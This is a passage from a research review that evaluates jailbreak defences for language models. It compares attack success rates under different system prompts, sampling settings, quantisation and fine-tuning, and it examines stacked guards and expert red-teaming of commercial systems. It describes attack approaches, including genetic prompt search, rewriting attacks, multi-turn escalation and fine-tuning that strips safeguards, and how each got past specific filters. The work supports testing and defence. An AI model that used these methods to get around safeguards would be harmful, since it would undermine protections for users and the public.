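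On this account, a system prompt shifts the model towards refusing or answering before it generates any text. The model's activations depend on the system prompt, the request and the attack text together, which would explain why the same personality can make one model refuse more and another refuse less, or have opposite effects on one model under different attacks.

The correlation of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it looks. A classifier that predicts individual successes well will almost inevitably give higher averages to configurations with more successes, and there were only a few configurations to compare. A better test applies the direction found with the personality prompts to the 15 role prompts. In that test, the direction ranked successes above failures 89% of the time, and the correlation with ASR fell to 0.61. Park and colleagues describe the direction as predictive and don't claim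 that it causes the refusals. To test for causation, they would have to move the activations along the direction and see whether the ASR changed.

### Sampling temperature

Park and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature 0, although many products use a higher setting. Raising the temperature on Llama 2 7B had opposite effects on the gaps between personalities under the two attacks, which a test at one temperature could miss. Under the grey-box attack, the default ASR rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1, and the gaps narrowed. The 56-point jump would therefore probably be smaller in a product that samples at ordinary temperatures. Under the white-box attack, the rates were almost equal at temperature 0 and spread out as the temperature rose.

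A change in sampling can also reverse the ranking of two models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, measured an ASR of 0.3% for Llama 2 7B and 9.2% for Gemma 7B under standard settings. With altered sampling, including a temperature of 0.95, Llama's ASR was 29.8% and Gemma's was 9.4%. Extra attempts may account for some of Llama's increase, because the study followed Huang and colleagues' procedure, which counts the best of many answers, but they would not explain why Gemma's ASR barely changed.

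These experiments, like Chouldechova and colleagues' tests of 49 sampling settings, measure only the model's own refusals.

### Reasoning mode and longer conversations

Most models discussed so far in this section are small and old. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. The tests used no custom system prompts or content filters, so the results describe the models rather than finished products.

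Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, in which the attacker sends only one message. The models also received an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks each, in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
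| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The two Grok rows are the cleanest comparison. Under the same test procedure, turning reasoning on lowered the multi-turn ASR by 44.83 points and the single-turn ASR by about 10 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain the multi-turn drop. The multi-turn attacks aren't fully independent, because they came from about 97 conversations per model. But even if each conversation counted as one observation, the standard error of the difference would be around 6 points.

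The comparison can't establish whether reasoning protects models in general. It covers one model from one company, and outsiders can't confirm that the two versions differ only in the reasoning setting. The multi-turn attacker also responds to what the model writes, so the two versions didn't face identical messages. Still, a deployer who turned reasoning off to save time or money would have had good reason to repeat the safety tests.

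The effect of extra turns is harder to isolate. All three Amazon Nova models had an ASR 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. Extra turns alone shouldn't make an attack less successful, because an attacker who can send several messages can always start with the best single message. The likely reason for the drop is that the two tests contained different material. Conley and Chang don't report using the same harmful requests in both, and they chose some of the prompts because they were known to work well. The single-turn rate is also calculated per prompt, while the multi-turn rate is calculated per attack, with nearly five attacks per conversation.

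The differences in the table therefore combine the effect of extra turns with the effect of different tests. The ranking of models within each test is more reliable, and the two rankings disagree enough that a single-turn score is a poor guide to how a model will handle a persistent attacker. The type of multi-turn attack mattered less on average than the choice of model. The ASR across all models ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, while the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 points on every type of attack.

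In a summary of the results, Cisco argues that if no model can withstand repeated attempts, protection has to come from outside the model, and names its own product, Cisco AI Defense. The experiment doesn't test this argument, though it may well be right, because Conley and Chang never added a guard and measured the multi-turn ASR again. They also took the success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation process without rechecking them. In earlier tests of eight open-weight models, Cisco also found that multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, at two to ten times the single-turn rate.

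### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, typically 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware. The rounding changes every weight slightly and could in principle harm refusals more than it harms general ability.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared versions of Qwen3 4B on 300 unsafe requests without jailbreaks. The full-precision model complied with 14.67% of them, an 8-bit version with 13.33%, a simple 4-bit version with 19.00%, and a version made with AWQ, a method that preserves the most influential weights more precisely, with 11.00%. The simple 4-bit version complied with 13 more requests than the full-precision model, a difference within the range of chance if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. On a separate test of requests to deceive people, the same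 4-bit version complied with 53.67%, up from 42.67%, which is a large enough difference to take seriously.

A smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, seemed to fare much worse, with compliance rising from 57% at full precision to 78% in the 4-bit version. However, many of the extra "unsafe" answers may have been useless text that the judge misclassified. A simple test for repeated phrases flagged 42% of the 4-bit version's answers as incoherent, compared with 3% at full precision, and the model's score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%.

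Agnihotri and colleagues also searched for a single piece of text that would jailbreak the 4-bit version of Qwen3 4B but not the full-precision version. The text they found widened the gap between the two from 8 to 14 points on new requests, mostly because the full-precision version refused more often. The effect is modest, but it means someone who tests only the original model could miss an attack that works on the compressed one.

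Results for other models vary. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) reports a baseline in which Llama 3.2 3B had a jailbreak ASR of 3.3% at full precision, 4.8% at 8 bits and 4.0% at 4 bits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found larger effects with AWQ at 4 bits, where the ASR rose from 29.8% to 42.4% on Llama 2 7B and from 9.4% to 17.9% on Gemma 7B. Both comparisons use the altered sampling settings. Comparing Llama's 42.4% with its 0.3% under standard settings would greatly exaggerate the effect of quantisation.

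*MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence for quantised models, describes them as far more susceptible to jailbreaks than the originals. The figures above don't support such a general claim, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. *MOMAT* is more persuasive when it points out that a quantised model on a phone or other small device often has no separate guard or server-side monitoring, so its own refusals may be the only protection.

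These experiments all measure the model's own refusals. None tests whether an added defence helps the quantised version as much as the full-precision one. A guard that runs separately at full precision would probably keep most of its value. A self-reminder seems more at risk, because it relies on the safety training and instruction-following ability that quantisation may have damaged.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

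Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on examples of a particular task. This changes the weights, so it technically produces a new model, but the deployer may still expect the original safety training to hold. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data removed part of a model's safeguards. In one of those studies, examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken the safeguards most. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that safeguards weakened more when the new training data closely resembled the original safety training data.

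Some quantisation methods include a round of training, which makes the effects of quantisation and training hard to separate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried three such methods with only ten harmless examples. At 4 bits, Llama 2 7B's ASR rose from 0.3% to between 17% and 42%, and Gemma 7B's from 9.2% to between 21% and 39%. They also propose a repair that retrains only the weights most important for safety, using the original model as a guide, and report that it restores the quantised models to about their original level of safety.

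*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) connects the damage to the refusal-related activations described above. It builds on later work that found several refusal directions that form a cone. In Asif and Amiri's tests, fine-tuning moved the model's activations on harmful requests away from this cone and shifted the cone itself.

Their remedy is to penalise any change that fine-tuning makes along the refusal directions. If h is an activation before the change and h̃ the same activation after it, the training adds a penalty proportional to

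‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

where P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. The model can still change freely in every other direction to learn its new task.

In their main test, they fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, which is closer to sabotage than to ordinary customisation. Without the penalty, Llama 3.1 8B then had an ASR between 69% and 75% on three sets of harmful requests. With it, the ASR was 2% or less, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to 67%. The method preserves a model's own refusals and has to be applied during fine-tuning, so it doesn't help a deployer who receives a model that another company has already customised.

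### Fine-tuning the guard itself

A separate guard keeps its weights when the deployer fine-tunes the target model. But the deployer may also fine-tune the guard, for instance to adapt it to medical or legal text. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to measure the effect of fine-tuning an added defence. It tested three guards before and after fine-tuning each on 2,000 harmless examples of ordinary instructions and answers. Each guard was then given 20 harmful prompts.

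| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after | Unclear outputs before | Unclear outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

Hossain and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that Granite Guardian collapsed completely. They counted refusals by searching for keywords in 20 outputs per guard, although a guard's job is to label text as safe or unsafe. The unaltered version of Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard, "refused" only 5% of harmful prompts, which suggests that the measure doesn't capture what guards do. After fine-tuning, the distance between Granite Guardian's activations for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero. This looks more like a broken model or a measurement error than a gradual loss of the ability to recognise harm.

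A larger test of WildGuard is somewhat more convincing. After fine-tuning, its attack success rate over four public sets of harmful requests rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, with an increase on every set. However, this appears to be the share of WildGuard's own outputs that Llama Guard 3 judged harmful, whereas a deployer needs to know how many attacks WildGuard would let through to the model it protects. The training data also differed from what a sensible deployer would use, because it taught the guards to follow instructions and included no examples of text to classify.

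Hossain and colleagues developed a penalty, broadly similar to Asif and Amiri's, that protects the activations that separate harmful from harmless text. It restored Granite Guardian's refusal rate to 75% and reduced WildGuard's ASR to 3.6%, below where it had started. The 75% figure has the same weaknesses as the original measurement. Adjusting the guard's threshold instead of its weights is simpler and avoids this risk, but it may leave the guard poorly suited to specialist text.

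### Tools

Tool use is the setting with the least evidence. None of the experiments described here keeps a model and a set of attacks fixed while switching tools on and off. Park and colleagues leave tool use to future work, and Conley and Chang acknowledge that their tests may under-represent failures that involve tools. Hossain and colleagues present their guards as protection for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, but they did not test the guards inside a working agent.

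Tools probably affect how well a defence works. Search results and other tool outputs become part of the model's input, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that even innocuous text can change whether an attack succeeds. A search tool can also give the model harmful details that it never learned in training and can then pass on to the user. An agent can cause harm through an action while its written answer looks harmless, and an output filter that checks only the answer would miss the action.

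A useful experiment would give the same model the same requests with and without tools, then repeat both conditions with a named defence. It would have to score the agent's actions as well as its answers, because an attack success rate based only on answers could stay stable while harmful actions increased.

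## Experiments with several defences combined

According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are combining several defences to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails, a strategy called defence in depth. Deployers who use it need to know whether the whole combination still works on another model or against another attacker.

### When failure rates multiply

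Suppose that two layers check the same input and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 1% if their misses are independent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, the layers let through 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%. The second layer then misses 37% of the attacks that get past the first, although it misses only 10% of attacks overall. A correlated layer can still be worth having, but it stops a smaller share of the remaining attacks than its overall miss rate suggests.

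Correlations between the misses of two defences can be larger than 0.3. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that review the actions an AI agent proposes. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% of dangerous actions were missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.43. Fixed text-matching rules combined with one such judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Using different mechanisms seems to have helped, though nobody was trying to get past the filters in this test.

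Cunningham and colleagues pair a probe with an external guard, which has the same advantage. This pairing lowered the ASR on recorded jailbreaks more than pairing two external guards did, though those attacks weren't aimed at the combination either.

### Three kinds of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured shared failure against an attacker who knows the defence. They used two small models from 2023, Vicuna 7B, which has weak safety training, and Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily. They attacked each model with 100 harmful requests, in three independent runs, behind seven safeguards:

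- a filter that blocks text the target finds improbable;
- a simple statistic that flags odd strings of characters;
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks prompts and answers;
- two linear probes, which read the target's activations at an early and a middle layer;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- a perturbation defence, which has the target answer several randomly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority, whether that is refusing or complying.

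They argue that researchers easily confuse three quantities.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same requests are vulnerable | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which requests succeed | Whether an attacker who adapts to each safeguard can get the same harmful help past both |
| The same inputs get through | Put identical prompts to every safeguard | Whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, which is what the formula above describes |
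| The assembled stack fails | Attack all the safeguards together | What the deployer actually faces |

A fluent prompt asking for poison-making instructions might get past the improbable-text filter, and a different, innocently worded prompt for the same instructions might get past the guard model. The request is then vulnerable under each safeguard separately, but neither prompt necessarily gets past the two together.

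### Repeating the attack with no safeguard

The main attack was a genetic search, which evolves readable prompts and tests them against the safeguard as it goes. Because the search is random, two runs don't succeed on exactly the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times on undefended Vicuna, where it succeeded 74% of the time, and found an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. With no safeguard in place, the runs correlated because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The correlation between two safeguards' failures therefore has to exceed 0.62 before it can be attributed to the safeguards.

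No pair of defences had a correlation clearly above the control. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five were above the control, by at most 0.026, while the control varied by 0.094 depending on which two runs were compared. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded without a defence reduced the average correlation by 71%. Pairs that include the guard had correlations close to zero because the guard blocked nearly everything, which left little variation to correlate.

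The correlations are high, so this is not evidence that the safeguards fail independently. Whatever causes the correlations, a deployer can't expect the combined failure rate to be as low as the product of the individual rates. But the experiment doesn't show which mechanisms share a weakness.

In the test with identical inputs, the improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. The correlation is therefore not evidence of a serious shared weakness. The odd-string statistic blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always scoring the undefended model on the same prompts, since a safeguard that does nothing will produce identical results.

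### Attacking the assembled stack

A deployer who hasn't attacked the full stack might predict its ASR by counting the requests that succeeded against every layer in separate tests. These are the results on Vicuna for three of the stacks.

| Stack | Strongest layer alone | Predicted from separate tests | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
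| The two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |

The attack success rate was about the same with all seven layers as with the guard model alone. The six weaker layers combined did somewhat better than the best of the six alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of defences, and no pair did better than its stronger defence alone, so the second layer added overhead but no measurable protection.

They attribute the gap between the predicted and measured results to interactions between the layers of defence. I think randomness in the attack could account for much of it.

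Two runs against undefended Vicuna, each with an ASR of 74% and correlated at 0.62, would both succeed on about 67% of requests. The same calculation would predict a 7-point improvement from two layers that do nothing, and the gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. Whatever caused these gaps, testing the layers separately made the stack look safer than it was.

### A second attack reverses the ranking

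Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried another attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. This attack tested about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | ASR, genetic search | ASR, rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
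| Perturbation defence | 65% | 19% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |

The smaller budget explains why the rewriting attack did worse against most safeguards, but it can't explain why the attack did better against the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the guard flags the genetic search's stock phrases as a jailbreak attempt, while the rewriting model finds wording that the guard classifies as an innocent question.

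With the guard in place, 81% of rewriting attacks failed, compared with 78% without it. The guard's effect may be slightly larger than those 3 points, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had already worked on the undefended model. The refusal prompt, which looked useless against the genetic search, prevented about two-thirds of the rewriting attack's successes. A deployer who had tested only against the genetic search would have kept the guard and dropped the refusal prompt.

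Scoring errors are too small to explain the guard's results, although they may affect comparisons where the differences are small. The main judge, a language model, declined to score 240 of about 8,000 responses. Most of those 240 were successful attacks. Counting the unscored responses as failures would have lowered the genetic search's ASR by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards, so a second model scored them.

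### False refusals and thresholds

The seven-layer stack on Vicuna refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts. When the layers were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of the 100. The stack also refused 23 prompts that no layer refused alone. Interactions between layers are a convincing explanation here, because nobody was searching for attacks and the result was the same in all three runs. The refusal prompt and the perturbation defence both change what the target writes, and together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone.

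Vicuna refused 8 of these prompts with no safeguards and 26 with only the guard model. Adding the other six layers to the guard model more than tripled the false refusals and lowered ASR by less than one percentage point. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen to test over-refusal, the full stack refused 398.

Thresholds also caused problems. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable detector to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, then tested the probes on other harmless text.

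| Harmless text | Blocked by middle-layer probe | Blocked by early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions used to set the threshold | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Harmless counterparts of the 100 harmful requests | 26% | 7% |
| Over-refusal test set | 15% | 1% |

A deployer who relied on the 1% setting could be wrong by a factor of 26. The counterparts are designed to resemble harmful requests, so ordinary customers would probably be blocked less often. The thresholds that Cunningham and colleagues set on public conversations carried over much better to Anthropic's traffic, perhaps because both consisted largely of everyday use.

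The middle-layer probe also shows that a detector can sort unmodified prompts well and still fail against an attack. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt at random, it scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time, and it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording. It blocked none of the 300 prompts from the genetic search, which had moved their scores into the range the probe gives to harmless text. The early-layer probe was better at telling two collections of harmless text apart than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it seems to detect mainly the topic or source of a text.

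### The better-aligned target

On Llama 2, the genetic search succeeded about 15% of the time without safeguards and never in 300 attempts against all seven layers. But with all seven layers, the model also refused all 500 harmless prompts in the two test sets. Before Alotaibi and Ahmed added any safeguards, Llama 2 already refused half of the first set and 88% of the second.

Without the guard model, the six-layer stack had an attack success rate of 6.3%, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests. The rate with the refusal prompt alone was 5.3%, so adding the other five layers gave no measurable improvement.

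The perturbation defence reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 54%, but on Llama 2 the rate went from 15% to 17%. Both comparisons used identical prompts with and without the defence, taken from the search against the undefended models. The defence relies on random changes to a prompt disrupting the jailbreak. If a model's refusals are fragile, the changes may disrupt those instead, and the majority vote then produces a harmful answer. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

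The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts on Llama 2, compared with 30 on Vicuna. Hardly any of the prompts it blocked on Llama 2 would have worked otherwise, so the higher block rate added almost no protection.

The control was of little use on this model because so few attacks succeeded. The correlations between pairs of undefended runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, the results appeared to confirm the finding from Vicuna, but after the third they no longer did.

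Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the whole stack of defences, the adversary and the target. In the notation used earlier, ASR(m, a, c, d) has no separate factor for d that a deployer could reuse for a new model or attack. Their evidence covers only two old models, single messages and one guard model, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that a figure for the defence alone can mislead.

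### CASCADE's recommended combinations

Luo and Han are more hopeful. For CASCADE, they tested 19 attacks and 15 defences in four steps.

1. They ran the attacks on six undefended models, from Vicuna to Claude Sonnet 4, and kept five that were effective and differed in type.
2. They measured how much the defences reduced the quality of ordinary answers on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and dropped the most damaging ones.
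3. They tested the remaining defences, singly and in groups at the same stage, on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Attacks succeed often on these models, which makes differences between defences easier to see.
4. They combined the preferred defences from different stages and tested them again.

Filters did far better than changes to the prompt. Averaged over the five attacks and two models, the best group of input filters removed 95% of successful attacks and the best group of output guards 88%, while the best group of prompt changes removed 31%. The self-reminder alone removed 18%, and the string that Zhou and colleagues optimised removed only 2%. Both had looked much stronger in earlier tests. One likely reason is that Luo and Han allowed up to 80 queries per request and counted a request as a success if any query worked.

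They recommend one combination for each of three priorities. To see whether these recommendations would generalise, they tested the combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 200 harmful requests, most of them new.

| Combination | Successes removed on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | On GPT-5.4-mini | On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Highest residual ASR on the newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
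| Security: two input filters, a self-reminder and three output guards | 97% | 100% | 96% | 16.5% |
| Answer quality: two input filters and two output guards | 95% | 92% | 96% | 13% |
| Low memory: two input filters | 87% | 90% | 85% | 57% |

The averages transferred well, staying within four percentage points of the originals, but they don't show a serious weakness in the low-memory pair. When a language model rewrote and disguised the requests, the ASR with that pair in place was 21.5% on GPT-5.4-mini and 57% on Gemini. It was foreseeable that this weakness would transfer too, since the same attack had got past the same filters 43% of the time on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5.

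On GPT-5.4-mini, the low-memory pair and the answer-quality combination have similar averages, at 90% and 92%, but the answer-quality combination never left an ASR above 1%. Its average is only 92% because three of the five attacks rarely worked even without a defence. One of them succeeded on only 4 of 200 undefended requests, so a single remaining success counted as a 25% failure.

The defences' side effects depend on which harmless text is used to test them, as they did with the probes' thresholds. The two larger combinations refused 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts near the safety boundary, while the low-memory pair refused 1.2%. But on ordinary instructions, the low-memory pair reduced the answer-quality score by 6% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10% on Gemini, while the larger combinations changed it by no more than 2.5%.

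Luo and Han didn't calculate correlations, but their results allow a rough check of whether the layers worked independently. Against the rewriting attack on Vicuna, the answer-quality combination's input filters left an ASR of 48% and its output guards 11% when each was used alone. Together they left 4%, slightly better than the 6% or so expected if the layers were independent. Against an attack that hides the request inside a template, the filters left 19%, the guards 56%, and the two together 20%. The expected rate was about 11%, so the output guards added nothing to the filters. These rates count the best of many attempts, so multiplication is only an approximate guide, but how much a second layer helped clearly varied with the attack.

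### How far to trust the more hopeful result

Luo and Han chose attacks by their success on undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences, which they acknowledge could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. Their check on newer models is therefore good evidence that the combinations transfer between targets under familiar attacks, but it provides much less evidence about a new attacker. The guard model that went from 3% to 19% in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests shows how much a new attacker can matter.

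They also picked the best defences at each stage before combining them, which could miss interactions between stages. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found many such interactions among defences against prompt injection. One stack of four defences stopped every fixed attack, but the agent it protected completed only 5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 80% with no defences. Most of the failures they examined came from combining the defences, for instance when one defence reworded text that a later one needed to check. With a stack of two other defences, the agent completed 77.5% of its tasks. Both stacks had an ASR of 8% against attacks that took account of the full stack, so the four-defence stack made the agent much less useful without making it more secure on that measure.

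However, Alotaibi and Ahmed's pessimism rests on a stack with one strong layer and six weak ones. They did not test two or three good guard models together, the combination Luo and Han recommend for security. The two studies are compatible, and neither shows how several strong guards would fare against an attacker who adapts to all of them. The closest evidence is in *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), where a layered pipeline cut the ASR of fixed attacks to 0%, but an attack built to defeat its stages reached 71%.

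## Expert attacks on live systems and published defences

In human red-teaming, a developer authorises skilled people to attack a system and report what they find. Most of the attacks described so far came from a fixed list of prompts or from a program with a set budget. A human expert can notice what triggers a filter, invent a new technique, and keep going for hours. Red-teamers can also attack a commercial system with its filters and monitoring in place, whereas most laboratory studies tested bare models or defences that the researchers had put together themselves.

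The best-known public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of its red team, describes a universal jailbreak as a method that a user can follow through a harmful process involving many exchanges with the model. This is much harder to achieve than a single harmful answer, which is what most fixed prompt sets test for. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which a system refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, but gave a full recipe after the team's own algorithm sent it thousands of questions and prompts.

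A successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is secure, because a better team, or the same team with another week, might have succeeded.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI had found universal jailbreaks by December 2025 that took very different amounts of work. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break another released six months later.

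The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found, so an attack success rate measured with them would have shown almost no difference between the systems, although one was clearly harder to break. AISI attributes this kind of progress to new forms of safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

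The 40-fold figure compares times that cover different work. The expert broke the earlier system with a publicly known attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. The 7 hours for the later system include inventing a new jailbreak. If that jailbreak became public before the developer blocked it, the later system might also be broken in minutes.

Each of these times also comes from one team's attack on one system, so the variation between experts is unknown. AISI expects a novice to take far longer, and warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The red team has also built more sophisticated attacks as defences have improved, so an hour of its work probably achieves more now than it did in 2024.

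AISI doesn't name the two systems, which is the biggest limitation for judging transfer. The systems may differ in their weights, safety training and monitoring all at once. The later system was harder to break, but readers can't tell which defence was responsible or whether it would help another model as much.

### Provider, kind of harm and form of access

AISI found three large sources of variation in how long its experts needed. Davies gives these approximate figures:

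| What differs | Better defended | Less well defended |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, for recent models | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| The kind of harm, for one model | 5 hours for a narrow set of biological requests | 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
| The form of access | Closed models | Open-weight models, about 15 times easier to break |

These are examples, not averages, but the gap within one model (30-fold) is larger than the gap between providers (tenfold). A separate monitoring model may cover only one kind of harm, which leaves the others to the target model's own refusals. AISI adds that harmful requests are easier to block without annoying ordinary users when few legitimate requests resemble them. It also found that, even within one category, some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

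Differences between providers depend mostly on how much work each company has put into its defences and which of its systems it chooses to protect most strongly. Open-weight models are harder to defend because attackers can cheaply remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. A closed model can have a milder version of this problem if the provider lets customers fine-tune it or offers an interface without some of the usual safeguards.

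Timm and colleagues found similar unevenness between two versions of one product. Experts built attacks that included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas tested (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats), the newer version had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. A deployer who read only the biological results would have thought the upgrade much safer than it was.

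### Capability explains little of the difference

A more capable model might be better at recognising when somebody is trying to trick it. AISI looked for this effect in data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI models in many situations. It measured how often a selection of these attacks, covering a range of harmful requests, succeeded on each model, and compared the rates with the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

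More capable models tended to be a little more robust, but the relationship was weak. Differences in GPQA score account for roughly a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Even this small trend may not be an effect of capability, because companies that can afford to build the most capable models can also afford more safety work.

AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on the effort and resources that developers put into building, testing and deploying defences. The differences between kinds of harm are good evidence for this, since a model's general capability is the same whether the request concerns biology or something else. But AISI doesn't measure effort directly, so its conclusion is a judgement by people who have worked closely with the companies. The competition measured the success rates of selected attacks, while the red team measured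 hours, so the competition's weak trend and the red team's 40-fold difference aren't on the same scale.

AISI adds that greater capability can make a system easier to attack if its monitoring model is too weak to process the languages and encodings that the main model can, the mismatch Wei and colleagues warned about.

### Red-team results from 2026

AISI's later tests have focused on cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking how effective the final set-up was.

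The six hours are not evidence of a decline from the seven hours in the earlier test, because the kind of harm and the attackers' tools were different.

GPT-5.6 followed in July. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI's documentation records that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some of them within hours. The jailbroken model could still carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and its scores on public hacking benchmarks apparently didn't fall. OpenAI reproduced these attacks and added mitigations.

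This is compatible with the clean result Timm and colleagues reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the same family. They used only static attacks, which do not adapt to the target, and deliberately excluded methods that search against a live system. They also ran their tests in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had dealt with the attacks AISI reported.

The leaderboard tests separately measure how much expertise matters when the attacks are static. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 random combinations from a pool of 67 known techniques, and experts chose another 500 from the same pool. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of harm.

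| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts' static combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, but they mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Across the ten pairings of these two models with an area of harm, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Expertise did not help against the two best-defended models.

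Universal jailbreaks may exist even though none were found in 1,000 combinations. If those combinations were a simple random sample, the true share that work could be as high as 0.3%, or hundreds of thousands of the more than 100 million combinations the pool allows. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker with the same toolkit would need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, compared with $58 for Grok. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit that depends on how long the search ran. An attacker with better methods could spend less, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

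"Universal" also has no agreed meaning. Timm and colleagues use their 75% threshold, while Anthropic's definition requires that a user can interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. A technique could meet the first definition but not the second, so two reports that a system has no known universal jailbreak may mean different things.

### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

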